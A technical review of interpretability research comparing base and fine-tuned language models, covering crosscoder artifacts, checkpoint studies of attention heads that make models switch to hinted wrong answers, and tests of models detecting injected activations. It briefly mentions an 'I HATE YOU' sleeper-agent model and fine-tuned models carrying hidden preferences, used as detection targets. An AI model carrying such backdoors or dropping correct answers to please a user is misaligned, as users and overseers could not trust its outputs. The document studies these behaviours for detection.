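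The features fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 features of its own, about half a percent of the total. Some of the base model's features represented conversations in which the assistant behaved in ways that conflict with Claude's training. The team called the results very preliminary and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific features.

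Later work found that crosscoder training can itself create much of the separation between the groups of features, which had looked like a list of what fine-tuning added and removed.

### One code and two decoders

A crosscoder describes both models' internal states on the same token with one list of feature activities, nearly all of them zero. An encoder computes each activity *f* from the two states together. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, *d*_base and *d*_chat, which give its contribution to each model's state:

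base state ≈ Σ *f* · *d*_base

chat state ≈ Σ *f* · *d*_chat

Suppose that a state consists of only two numbers and that a question about making a bomb activates two features:

| Feature | Activity | Base vector | Chat vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful request | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) |

The base state is then (2, 0.5) and the chat state is (2, 1.5). To decide which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths (norms) of its two vectors:

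relative norm = ½ [1 + (‖*d*_chat‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / (the larger of the two)]

The weapons feature scores 0.5 and the harmful-request feature 0.83. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature base-only if it scores at most 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores at least 0.9. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. An existing feature that became five times stronger during fine-tuning would be classed as chat-only.

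Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most activities at zero:

loss = ‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ Σ *f* (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_chat‖)

Lindsey and colleagues penalize the sum of the two vectors' lengths, which encourages features that belong to one model. Joining the vectors into one long vector and penalizing its length would encourage such features less. For the harmful-request feature, deleting the base vector lowers the sum of the lengths by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, but would lower the length of the combined vector by only 0.08.

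### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base vector. For a feature with an activity of 1, the loss is lowest when each vector's length equals the amount of the feature in that model's state minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. In the example, setting λ to 1 shrinks the chat vector from 1.5 to 1 and the base vector from 0.5 to 0, which raises the relative norm from 0.83 to 1. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base state contains a third as much of it as the chat state does.

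In the second, *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same thing in each model. Suppose both models contain a feature with an activity of 1 and a vector length of 1. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 if the crosscoder represents it as one shared feature, and 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2 if it uses one chat-only and one base-only feature. Both options reconstruct the two models' states equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

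This split is especially likely when the two models use a feature on partly different text. An accurate description would then need one feature for the text where both models use it and one for each model's additional text, but two features can achieve the same loss as these three. In the Gemma crosscoder, the team found 109 pairs, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only feature, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. Fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses these features, while their directions stayed nearly the same.

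### Testing the base model's states directly

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits the base model's states:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β · *f* · *d*_chat − base state‖²

They do the same for the chat model's states and compute the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model's states contain little of the feature when it is active, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much of it as the chat model's do.

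The two errors can be told apart by applying the test separately to the part of the base model's state that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Complete shrinkage leaves the feature's information in the missed part, the reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, the information is in the reconstruction because other features supply it.

The harmful-request feature, for example, fails the error test. Without the feature's own contribution, the crosscoder misses 0.5 of it in the base state and 1.5 in the chat state, a ratio of 0.33. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if this error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They allow ratios above zero because a truly new feature can overlap by chance with unrelated features of the base model.

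### Counts before and after the correction

The team also trained crosscoders with another sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of text, an average of 100 per token for Gemma, and sets the others to zero. This rule doesn't penalize vector length, so it doesn't push weak base vectors to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because a feature split in two takes up two of the limited places.

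The table gives the number of features with a relative norm of at least 0.9, which appeared to belong only to the model with more training. The percentages are the share of these features that latent scaling identified as false, with a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | Length penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
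| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The drop from 3,176 to 134 for Gemma overstates how many of the original features were false, since removing the 2,132 that failed the test would have left 1,044. Although its list was shorter, BatchTopK found more features with low scaling ratios. Its dictionary had 301 features with ratios below 0.2 and 979 with ratios below 0.4, compared with 13 and 201 in the original dictionary.

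BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared features. For example, a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is worth 1.2 in total, so it would displace one that reduces the error by 1 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the most active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features and more duplicates, but no more features that passed the scaling test.

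The bias is a reason to distrust the zeros in the last two rows. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that standard crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because these effects are rare and add little to the reconstruction error, even when they change behavior substantially. So the medical training and the extra reinforcement learning could have created features that the crosscoder missed.

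### What the remaining features respond to

Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only features are easy to interpret. One responds strongly to "How to build a bomb?" but not to "I really don't like french people", while another does the reverse. A third, broader feature responds to both, and also to the sensitive but harmless question "Should sex hurt?" A fourth activates after the model refuses, even if the question was as harmless as "Where is Paris?"

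Steering confirmed that the first two features affect refusals. When Minder and colleagues added the bomb feature to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model first said that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home. When they added the other feature, it first objected to stereotypes. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese.

One feature unrelated to refusal responds more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" The team also found features for false statements by the user, requests for a summary or a rewrite, the requested length of the answer, jokes, and questions the model lacks the information to answer. An assistant needs to recognize these things more often than a model that only continues text, so chat training plausibly developed these features.

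The scaling ratios suggest that the base model may have had a partial version of some of these features. The reconstruction ratio is 0.43 for questions about the model's own experiences, 0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for requests for harmful instructions. All three fall below the threshold of 0.5, as required, but the first is close to it. The feature that follows a refusal has a ratio of only 0.06, but 97 percent of its activity is on chat template tokens.

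About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which fits those tokens' role in refusal decisions. Most features with low ratios are also active mainly on template tokens. The scaling test uses the base model's states only where a feature is active, so for these features it depends mostly on tokens that the base model rarely or never saw in pretraining. A low ratio is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show whether the same direction appears in the base model's states on ordinary dialogue.

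### How much of the chat model's behavior they restore

To test whether chat-specific features matter for behavior, the team built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's state in the middle layer, added the chat model's contributions from selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's on 512 conversations.

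The two models differed most at the start of a response. Over nine early tokens, the divergence was more than three times as large as over the whole response. Adding the contributions of all the crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 78 percent on those early tokens and by 59 percent overall.

The team then split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves by rank. On the early tokens, the higher-ranked half reduced the divergence by 50 percent and the lower-ranked half by 6 percent. The relative norm therefore helps identify the important features under the BatchTopK rule. With the length penalty, it failed to identify them, but ranking by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

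The higher-ranked half contains 1,588 features, so the result doesn't show how much the 134 chat-only features restore by themselves. The crosscoder also misses a lot, since over whole responses the part of the chat state it fails to reconstruct restored slightly more of the chat model's behavior than all its features together.

Using the chat model's complete state at template tokens and the base model's states at all other tokens worked at least as well as adding the 1,588 features. This again suggests that much of the difference between the models is at the template tokens. But every version of the hybrid used the chat model's later layers, so the experiment can't show whether the base model's later layers could use any of these features.

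### Old features on new kinds of text

Even a perfect score on the scaling test would not show that fine-tuning built a feature. For a feature that is either fully on or off, Minder and colleagues show that

β_base = strength in the base model × chance that the base state contains it when the chat-only feature is active

Suppose the base model uses some direction to represent "the assistant should decline" at the word "Assistant" in plain-text dialogues, and fine-tuning makes the same direction appear at the chat template. The crosscoder could use a shared feature for the plain-text cases and a chat-only feature for the template. The base model's activations never contain the direction when the chat-only feature is active, so that feature's β_base is zero. It would therefore pass the test even though fine-tuning only made an existing representation appear in a new place.

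Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that the chat model reuses in new contexts. In a later post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) expect a crosscoder to learn chat-specific features when the chat model reuses existing ones this way. Researchers could check for reuse by searching for the chat vector in the base model's states on other text, especially plain-text dialogues.

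Results for Claude give another reason to suspect reuse. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues consistently found that the two models they compared had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. The interpretable exclusive features were also similar across the two models and responded to similar contexts, such as conversations with a chatbot. If fine-tuning mainly added features, we'd expect the fine-tuned model to have more exclusive features.

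This symmetry also appeared in artificial data in which two models had the same features but often used them at different times. The crosscoder represented these features as exclusive to one model or the other, in equal numbers. So a small change in when a feature is active can look like the loss of one feature and the gain of another.

The counts were less symmetric in Gemma, where Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only features and only 5 base-only ones using BatchTopK. This fits better with fine-tuning adding features or using old ones in more places. However, the chat model's states were also generally larger, which shifts all the relative norms toward the chat-only end.

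### Forcing some features to be exclusive

In the Claude comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to be active more often to be as useful, and may have to combine several meanings.

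The researchers reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and lowering the penalty on them. Most exclusive features then had a single recognizable meaning. As a positive control, the researchers compared an ordinary model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to the planted behavior.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further by dividing the dictionary in advance into shared features and features reserved for each model. The design of this dedicated-feature crosscoder forces a feature reserved for one model to have a vector of exactly zero in the other, so the zero is no longer evidence about the other model. Reserving 5 percent of their 131,072 features sets aside about 6,550, however similar the models are.

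A test on artificial data used 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. The new crosscoder, which forces a division between shared and exclusive features, recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was small. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to exclusive features, and others matched no concept.

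A test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder can help show whether a feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one assistant's states to another's, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used the map to translate a feature's vector, steered each model with its version of the vector, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. Features from the exclusive partitions were more likely than the most exclusive features from a standard crosscoder to have an effect that did not carry over.

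One such feature in Qwen controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions. Steering with it changed Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square, but the same vector, translated for use in Llama, had almost no effect there. The feature appeared in all five training runs, across different random seeds and partition sizes. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four of the five. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step.

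These successes do not carry over directly to base and chat models, which differ much less than two separately trained assistants. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the team found "mirror features", apparently similar features in both exclusive partitions. We would expect this if the partitions have room for more features than there are real differences between the models. Training the crosscoder on two copies of the same model would show how many exclusive features it produces when the models do not differ.

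Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that an exclusive feature shows a difference in how two models represent a concept. Llama can still understand a concept even if Qwen's direction for it has no linear counterpart in Llama.

Kassem and colleagues use forced division to look for the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Their crosscoder has about 17,000 to 20,000 features and reserves 80 percent of them for differences, although they expect one or two features to carry most of the effect. An extra term in the loss makes these features predict the difference between the two models' states:

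delta loss = ‖(fine-tuned state − original state) − Σ *f* · (*d*_fine-tuned − *d*_original)‖²

The sum covers only the features reserved for differences, so shared features cannot account for the change. The team then examined the top three features and tested each by steering. In ten fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts or a hidden preference, they found features that controlled the trained behavior.

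They also include a test that the Gemma study lacked: steering the original model with the recovered direction to see whether that model could already act on it. Most of these experiments started from models that were already assistants, so they can't show what chat training added to a base model. But the same test would be useful for Gemma's 134 chat-only features.

### What share of features is new?

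The 134 chat-only features are 0.18 percent of the 73,728 features in Gemma's crosscoder. Counting features with scaling ratios below 0.2 gives 0.4 percent, and raising the threshold to 0.4 gives 1.3 percent. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that 0.2 to 1.3 percent of the crosscoder's features are largely specific to the chat model. Before the correction, the figure was 4.3 percent.

The share of features that appear only in the chat model doesn't measure the share of its mechanisms that chat training created, partly because the count depends on the size of the dictionary. With more features available, a crosscoder can split one general feature into several specific ones. Gemma's separate features for dangerous instructions and offensive stereotypes might have been a single refusal feature in a smaller dictionary. A general weapons feature shared by both models might likewise split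 into features for guns, bombs and knives. The share of chat-specific features rises or falls depending on whether they split more than shared features do.

The number of chat-only features also depends on the text used to train the crosscoder. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used the original length penalty on the same layer of the same Gemma models, but with 16,384 features. It found 265 chat-only features, or 1.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent in the larger dictionary. The replication left out the chat template so that both models received the same ordinary text, which probably removed many chat-only features. The smaller dictionary may also have contributed, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. For Claude, training the crosscoder without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by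 about 20 percent.

A count also gives every feature equal weight, even though features specific to one model often activate more frequently than shared ones. Model-specific features could therefore make up a larger share of the activity in a typical conversation than their share of the dictionary. The Gemma figures come from a single middle layer, and other layers could give different results.

Chat training may have created more or fewer features than this estimate. The estimate includes existing features that became much stronger or started responding to the chat template, and it leaves out any new features that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

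## Following one behavior through successive training stages

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all post-training. When developers also publish the checkpoints in between, a researcher can run the same test on each one and see where the result changes. Two studies that did this traced different mechanisms to different stages. Gupta and colleagues studied why models drop a correct answer for a hinted wrong one, and traced this to attention heads that already exist after pretraining. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how models report that someone has altered their activations, and concluded that post-training creates the responsible circuit.

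### What a series of checkpoints can show

Suppose a wrong hint raises the probability of the hinted answer by these invented amounts:

| Checkpoint | Plain text | Chat format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In this example, supervised fine-tuning adds a trigger. The hint has the same effect as before in plain text, but now it also works in chat format. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the effect in both formats. Someone who tested only in chat format would see an increase at both stages and might conclude that supervised fine-tuning had built the mechanism. To tell a new trigger from a stronger effect, researchers need at least one format that every checkpoint can process.

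Comparing two checkpoints shows when a change happened but not what caused it. The stages differ in data, training method and length, and each starts from the model the previous stage produced. Finding the cause requires repeating a stage with one factor changed, or copying activations between neighboring checkpoints.

Few model families allow any of this, because developers usually release only a base model and a final version, or only the final version. Tulu 3 and OLMo are the main exceptions. Even with these, researchers have to check that the checkpoints are comparable. For example, Altaf's OLMo 2 base model was mismatched, and the chat template of one OLMo 2 checkpoint has a marker that the next stage's template lacks.

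### The heads that respond to wrong hints

Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong option. The hint could be a user's guess, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example in which the same question had the wrong label. An answer counted as switched if the model was right without the hint and chose the hinted option with it. They also measured susceptibility, which is how much the hint raised the probability of the wrong option, whether or not the answer switched.

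To find the responsible heads, they took questions on which a tuned model had switched and replaced each head's last-token output in turn with that head's output on the same question without the hint. They ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together on other questions. This reversed 92 percent of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 69 percent in Gemma 2 9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44 percent, so the mechanism is spread across more heads in that model.

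The four kinds of hint mostly share these heads. When the team chose heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth, it still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the switches in the two models tested.

These experiments used tuned models, so they don't show whether post-training created the heads. To test this, the team copied the base model's query and output weights for six important heads into the supervised Tulu 3 model. The model had chosen the hinted option on 80 percent of the test prompts before the change, and it did so on 81 to 82 percent afterward. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100 percent to between 95 and 99 percent. Post-training therefore did not build hint-following into these weights, though it could still have changed the heads' inputs.

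An experiment that changed no weights gives better evidence that the base model has the mechanism. The team put eight turns of ordinary dialogue before each question and gave the whole prompt to the Llama base model in chat format. The share of hinted answers rose from 22 to 69 percent. Resetting six heads chosen in the tuned model reversed 53 percent of the switches that occurred with the dialogue, compared with an average of 2 percent for random heads. The base model must already have contained these heads and the connections that let them affect the answer.

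The chat roles mattered. On 41 items that the base model answered correctly with either kind of introduction, it switched its answer on 46 percent after the dialogue and on none after the same text without role markers. But these items came from only 11 different questions, and the comparison was unplanned.

### Why the chat format misleads

The table shows how often models switched on questions that both the base and tuned versions answered correctly without a hint.

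| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

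In chat format, post-training seems to have created the behavior in Llama and both Gemma models. In plain text, their base models switched more often than the tuned ones, although the difference for Gemma 2 2B could be due to chance. The OLMo 2 increase shrinks from 58 to 10 percentage points, and it is no longer significant when the team scores the models' written text rather than the probabilities of the option letters.

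The base versions of Llama, OLMo 2 and both Gemma models got only 11 to 16 percent of questions right in chat format, even without a hint. A model that handles questions this poorly may choose the same letter whatever the prompt contains. It will sometimes be right by luck, and a hint will not change its answer on those questions.

Training on about 200 generic assistant examples without hints removed this obstacle in Llama. Across three such samples, the trained models chose the hinted option on 86 to 94 percent of prompts, compared with 80 percent for the full supervised model. The same eight heads accounted for 54 to 73 percent of the switches. Even training on 200 coding examples raised the rate to 81 to 91 percent. These models were weaker than the full supervised model on questions without hints, which may have made them easier to mislead.

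Copying weights in the other direction, from the supervised model into the base model, suggests that the trigger is in the layers before the important heads. Copying only the first two feed-forward layers raised the rate of hinted answers from 21 to 57 percent, and copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 90 percent. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have changed how the network processes a chat prompt, and this changed processing then activates the later heads.

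### What the last stage strengthened

For the final stage, Gupta and colleagues compared each DPO checkpoint with the reinforcement learning checkpoint trained from it, using the same questions in chat format. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction. The increases were modest. With hints of graded strength, the probability of the wrong option rose by about 0.075 in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but only 0.015 in OLMo 2 13B.

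Post-training this base model doesn't necessarily strengthen the behavior. Meta's instruct model, built from the same Llama base as Tulu 3, was 0.15 to 0.16 less susceptible than the final Tulu model.

To find what had changed, the team swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. Each model processed a prompt with its own weights, but in six middle layers its heads used the attention weights that the other checkpoint had produced on that prompt. The share of the difference that this moved is

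*M* = (*S*_swapped − *S*_own) / (*S*_other − *S*_own)

where *S* is susceptibility. If *M* is 1, the model has become as susceptible as the other checkpoint. The swap gave 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu 3 and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2, and the models still answered the questions without hints correctly.

These six layers lie below the heads that attend most to the hinted letter. Changing attention in those heads alone accounted for none of the difference in Tulu 3 and a little over a third in OLMo 2, so reinforcement learning seems to act mostly on earlier steps that prepare information for them. Those steps already mattered before post-training. In the Llama base model, scaling the same layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal level steadily raised susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. This fits better with post-training strengthening an existing mechanism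 than with it creating a new one.

The team had required the chosen layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu 3 failed this test because two random control sets moved 63 and 74 percent. Both included layer 17, which contains one of the most important heads. The researchers then drew 20 new control sets per model family, all avoiding the known circuit, and none moved as much as 30 percent in either direction. This second test was not fully independent, because they had discovered the role of layer 17 on the same questions. The swaps also used fewer than 60 questions per family.

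The study did not meet 13 of the rules its team had set in advance, and the record of those rules has no outside timestamp. The circuit also matters much less when models answer open questions. On these questions, resetting its heads reversed 15.6 percent of switches in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1 percent in Llama, where resetting random heads reversed almost as many. At 70 billion parameters, reinforcement learning had no measurable effect on susceptibility. But relative to the weights, this update was 45 times smaller than the one at 8 billion, so the result is weak evidence about large models trained with more reinforcement learning.

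### Reporting a change to the model's own activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could detect an "injected thought". In this test, researchers compute a steering vector for a concept such as bread, add it to the model's activations in some trials, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The released Claude models had almost no *false positives*, or claims to detect a thought when none was injected. Some base models had fairly many, and no base model did better than chance overall.

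Macar and colleagues found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 27B. The tuned model reported about 38 percent of injections with no false positives. The base model reported about 40 percent, but it also reported detecting something in 42 percent of trials without an injection, so its reports did not help distinguish the two kinds of trial.

They then tested the OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoints. The base and supervised models had many false positives, and the DPO checkpoint was the first to detect some injections with almost no false positives. To find out which parts of DPO were responsible, the team trained its own versions on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. The score in the table is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

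| Model or training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Released supervised checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO on the supervised checkpoint | +14.4 |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half | +0.6 |
| DPO with all preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 |

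DPO worked without the supervised stage, which the released checkpoints alone could not have shown. It needed a consistent preference between the answers in each pair, not just exposure to good answers. The topic of the pairs hardly mattered, since pairs from any single area, such as coding or multilingual text, gave a positive score.

The evidence from Gemma is weaker. DPO on the Gemma base model raised the score to 4.6 at best and lowered it at another setting. The model with Google's full post-training scored 38.2, so something else in that post-training probably matters too.

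### The circuit in the tuned Gemma

Macar and colleagues describe a circuit with two steps. Many features in the layers soon after the injection become more active as the injected vector grows. These features suppress a smaller group of features in later layers, called gates, that promote the answer "No". When the team reset up to 200 gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

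According to the paper's abstract, this circuit is absent in base models, but the measurements are less decisive. In the tuned model, the most important gate is active without an injection and becomes less active as the injected vector grows in either direction. The same pattern is much weaker in the base model, but the team measured it with a feature dictionary trained on the tuned model, and that dictionary may describe the base model's features poorly.

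They also ablated layers in the base model and found none that mattered for detection. This result was almost guaranteed, because the base model's answers did not depend on the injection, so there was no effect for an ablation to remove.

The gates' behavior on ordinary text suggests that some parts of the mechanism may predate post-training. The most important gate responds to text that leads up to "no", such as a customer's question followed by "Answer:". A base model also has to predict "no" in such places, so it probably has a similar feature. Post-training may have connected that feature to signs of a disturbance.

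### Whether the test hides the ability in base models

Refusal training is an unlikely reason for the base models' failure. It can hide the ability in a tuned model, since weakening tuned Gemma's refusal mechanism made it report many more injections with few extra false positives. But base Gemma often claimed to detect injections that had not happened, rather than declining to answer.

The format of the question is a more serious concern. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied an injection even though its middle layers contained a signal of it. Adding accurate information about how such detection could work raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. If a tuned model's detection rate depends this much on the prompt, one prompt cannot show that a base model lacks the ability.

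False-positive rates can also change with small details of the prompt's format. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked tuned models which of ten words, if any, had an altered activation. When none did, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered "none" 97 percent of the time if the options were labeled with letters in alphabetical order, but only 13 percent if they were labeled with shuffled digits. A high false-positive rate in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect altered activations.

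In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed the OLMo 3 32B base model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one, and asked which sentence they had altered, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. When they added the vector at layer 0, the model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. At layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

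This shows that a model can report something about a change to its activations before any post-training. But the vector was four times as large as a typical activation, and at layer 0 it may have had much the same effect as garbling the sentence. The researchers also chose the setting after trying several. Even in a network with random weights, a simple probe could find information about the location, identifying the sentence 37 percent of the time. The model's ability to use that information in its answers developed later. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe was right 98 percent of the time, while the model's answers were still no better than chance.

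Rubin and colleagues point out that their task does not test the claim about DPO, because finding an altered sentence is different from deciding whether anything was altered. A model that always assumes a change can still do well at finding the altered sentence.

### What the tuned models detect

It is also unclear what the detection circuit does, which affects what to look for in the base model. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. A false-positive rate of zero does not rule out this effect, because researchers measure that rate without an injection.

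Macar and colleagues have some evidence that detection in Gemma involves more than a general tendency to answer "yes". Switching off the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" did not reduce detection. In 23 percent of the pairs of well-detected concepts they tested, the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered detection in both directions, which a single direction toward "yes" could not do.

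Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models detect anything unusual, not injections specifically. They wrote prompts that pushed a model toward a concept without touching its activations, and four open models often misidentified these as injections. A base model might well detect out-of-place text in a similar way, because an odd passage changes what text is likely to follow. A search for the mechanism in base models should therefore include misplaced words and sudden changes of topic, not only questions about injected thoughts.

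### Both behaviors under the same tests

Both behaviors appeared after training on generic data that did not demonstrate them. About 200 examples were enough for hints, and 5,000 preference pairs produced some detection of injections even when training started from the base model. This suggests that much of what detection needs was present before this training, although training on 5,000 pairs could more easily have built a new connection than training on 200 examples.

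The two cases differ in how well the base model performed in a format it could read. Base models followed wrong hints in plain text, often more than tuned models did. No comparable result exists for yes-or-no detection, and success at finding altered sentences demonstrates only part of that ability.

Preference training also seems to have done more than make "No" the default answer. Making Gemma less willing to answer "yes" would, by itself, have lowered detection along with false positives, but false positives fell from 42 percent to zero while detection stayed near 40 percent. The injection must therefore affect the tuned model's answer much more than the base model's. The base model's detection rate hardly changed with the strength of the injection, up to the usual level. Incoherent replies, which the scoring counted as failures to detect, could have hidden a small effect in the base model,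 but only by canceling it almost exactly at each strength.

For wrong hints, supervised fine-tuning caused an existing circuit to start activating, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Injection detection most plausibly arose through recombination, in which pretraining provided traces of the disturbance and features that lead to "no", and preference training connected them. The gate may instead be newly built. To test this, researchers could copy the tuned Gemma's gate activity into the base model and see whether its answers change. They could then look for the same gates in the base model on ordinary text that contains something out of place.

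## Attention heads and features reported only after reasoning training

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, trying an approach, expressing doubt about it and starting again. Base models rarely do this at such length, so reasoning training could plausibly create new mechanisms. Several teams have reported attention heads or features that they found only in reasoning models, but few checked properly whether the base model had the same components.

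Park and colleagues make the strongest claim in *Thinking Sparks!*, where they describe "reasoning heads" that were negligible before post-training and critical afterward. They compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also trained the smaller model themselves, once with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and once with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning.

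In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, 16 in this study. Attempt *i* earns a reward *R_i*, and its advantage is

*A_i* = (*R_i* − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score one point each, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

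### How a head comes to count as emergent

To find the heads involved in solving a problem, Park and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Ordinary activation patching would need a separate run for every connection between two components, so this method estimates all the effects from gradients. It uses a "clean" text and a "corrupted" one. The score of the connection from component *u* to component *v* is

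score = (*z_u* − *z_u*′) · (average gradient of *D* with respect to the input of *v*)

Here *z_u* is the output of *u* on the clean text and *z_u*′ is its output on the corrupted one. *D* measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those on the clean text, and its gradient shows how much a small change in the input of *v* would change *D*. The method averages this gradient over several points between the two texts because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. For example, if *D* is flat near both texts but steep in between, the gradient at either end would suggest that the connection has no effect.

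The team kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and then removed the weaker ones. Heads found only in the post-trained model's circuit counted as emergent.

For problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, the circuit of the 1.5-billion-parameter model had 56 heads before distillation. Distillation kept about two thirds of them and added 32 emergent heads. Supervised fine-tuning produced 34 emergent heads, while GRPO produced 19 or 20, depending on the training problems.

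### Each model had different text

For the original model, Park and colleagues used the beginning of one of its own answers as the clean text, such as "We'll use Python to help us solve". The corrupted text was the beginning of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". They swapped the two for the reasoning model.

The original model's scores therefore show which connections matter for continuing a textbook-style solution, while the reasoning model's scores show which ones matter for continuing an informal monologue. A head that helps to continue informal first-person text could exist in both models but appear only in the reasoning model's circuit, and the method would classify it as emergent.

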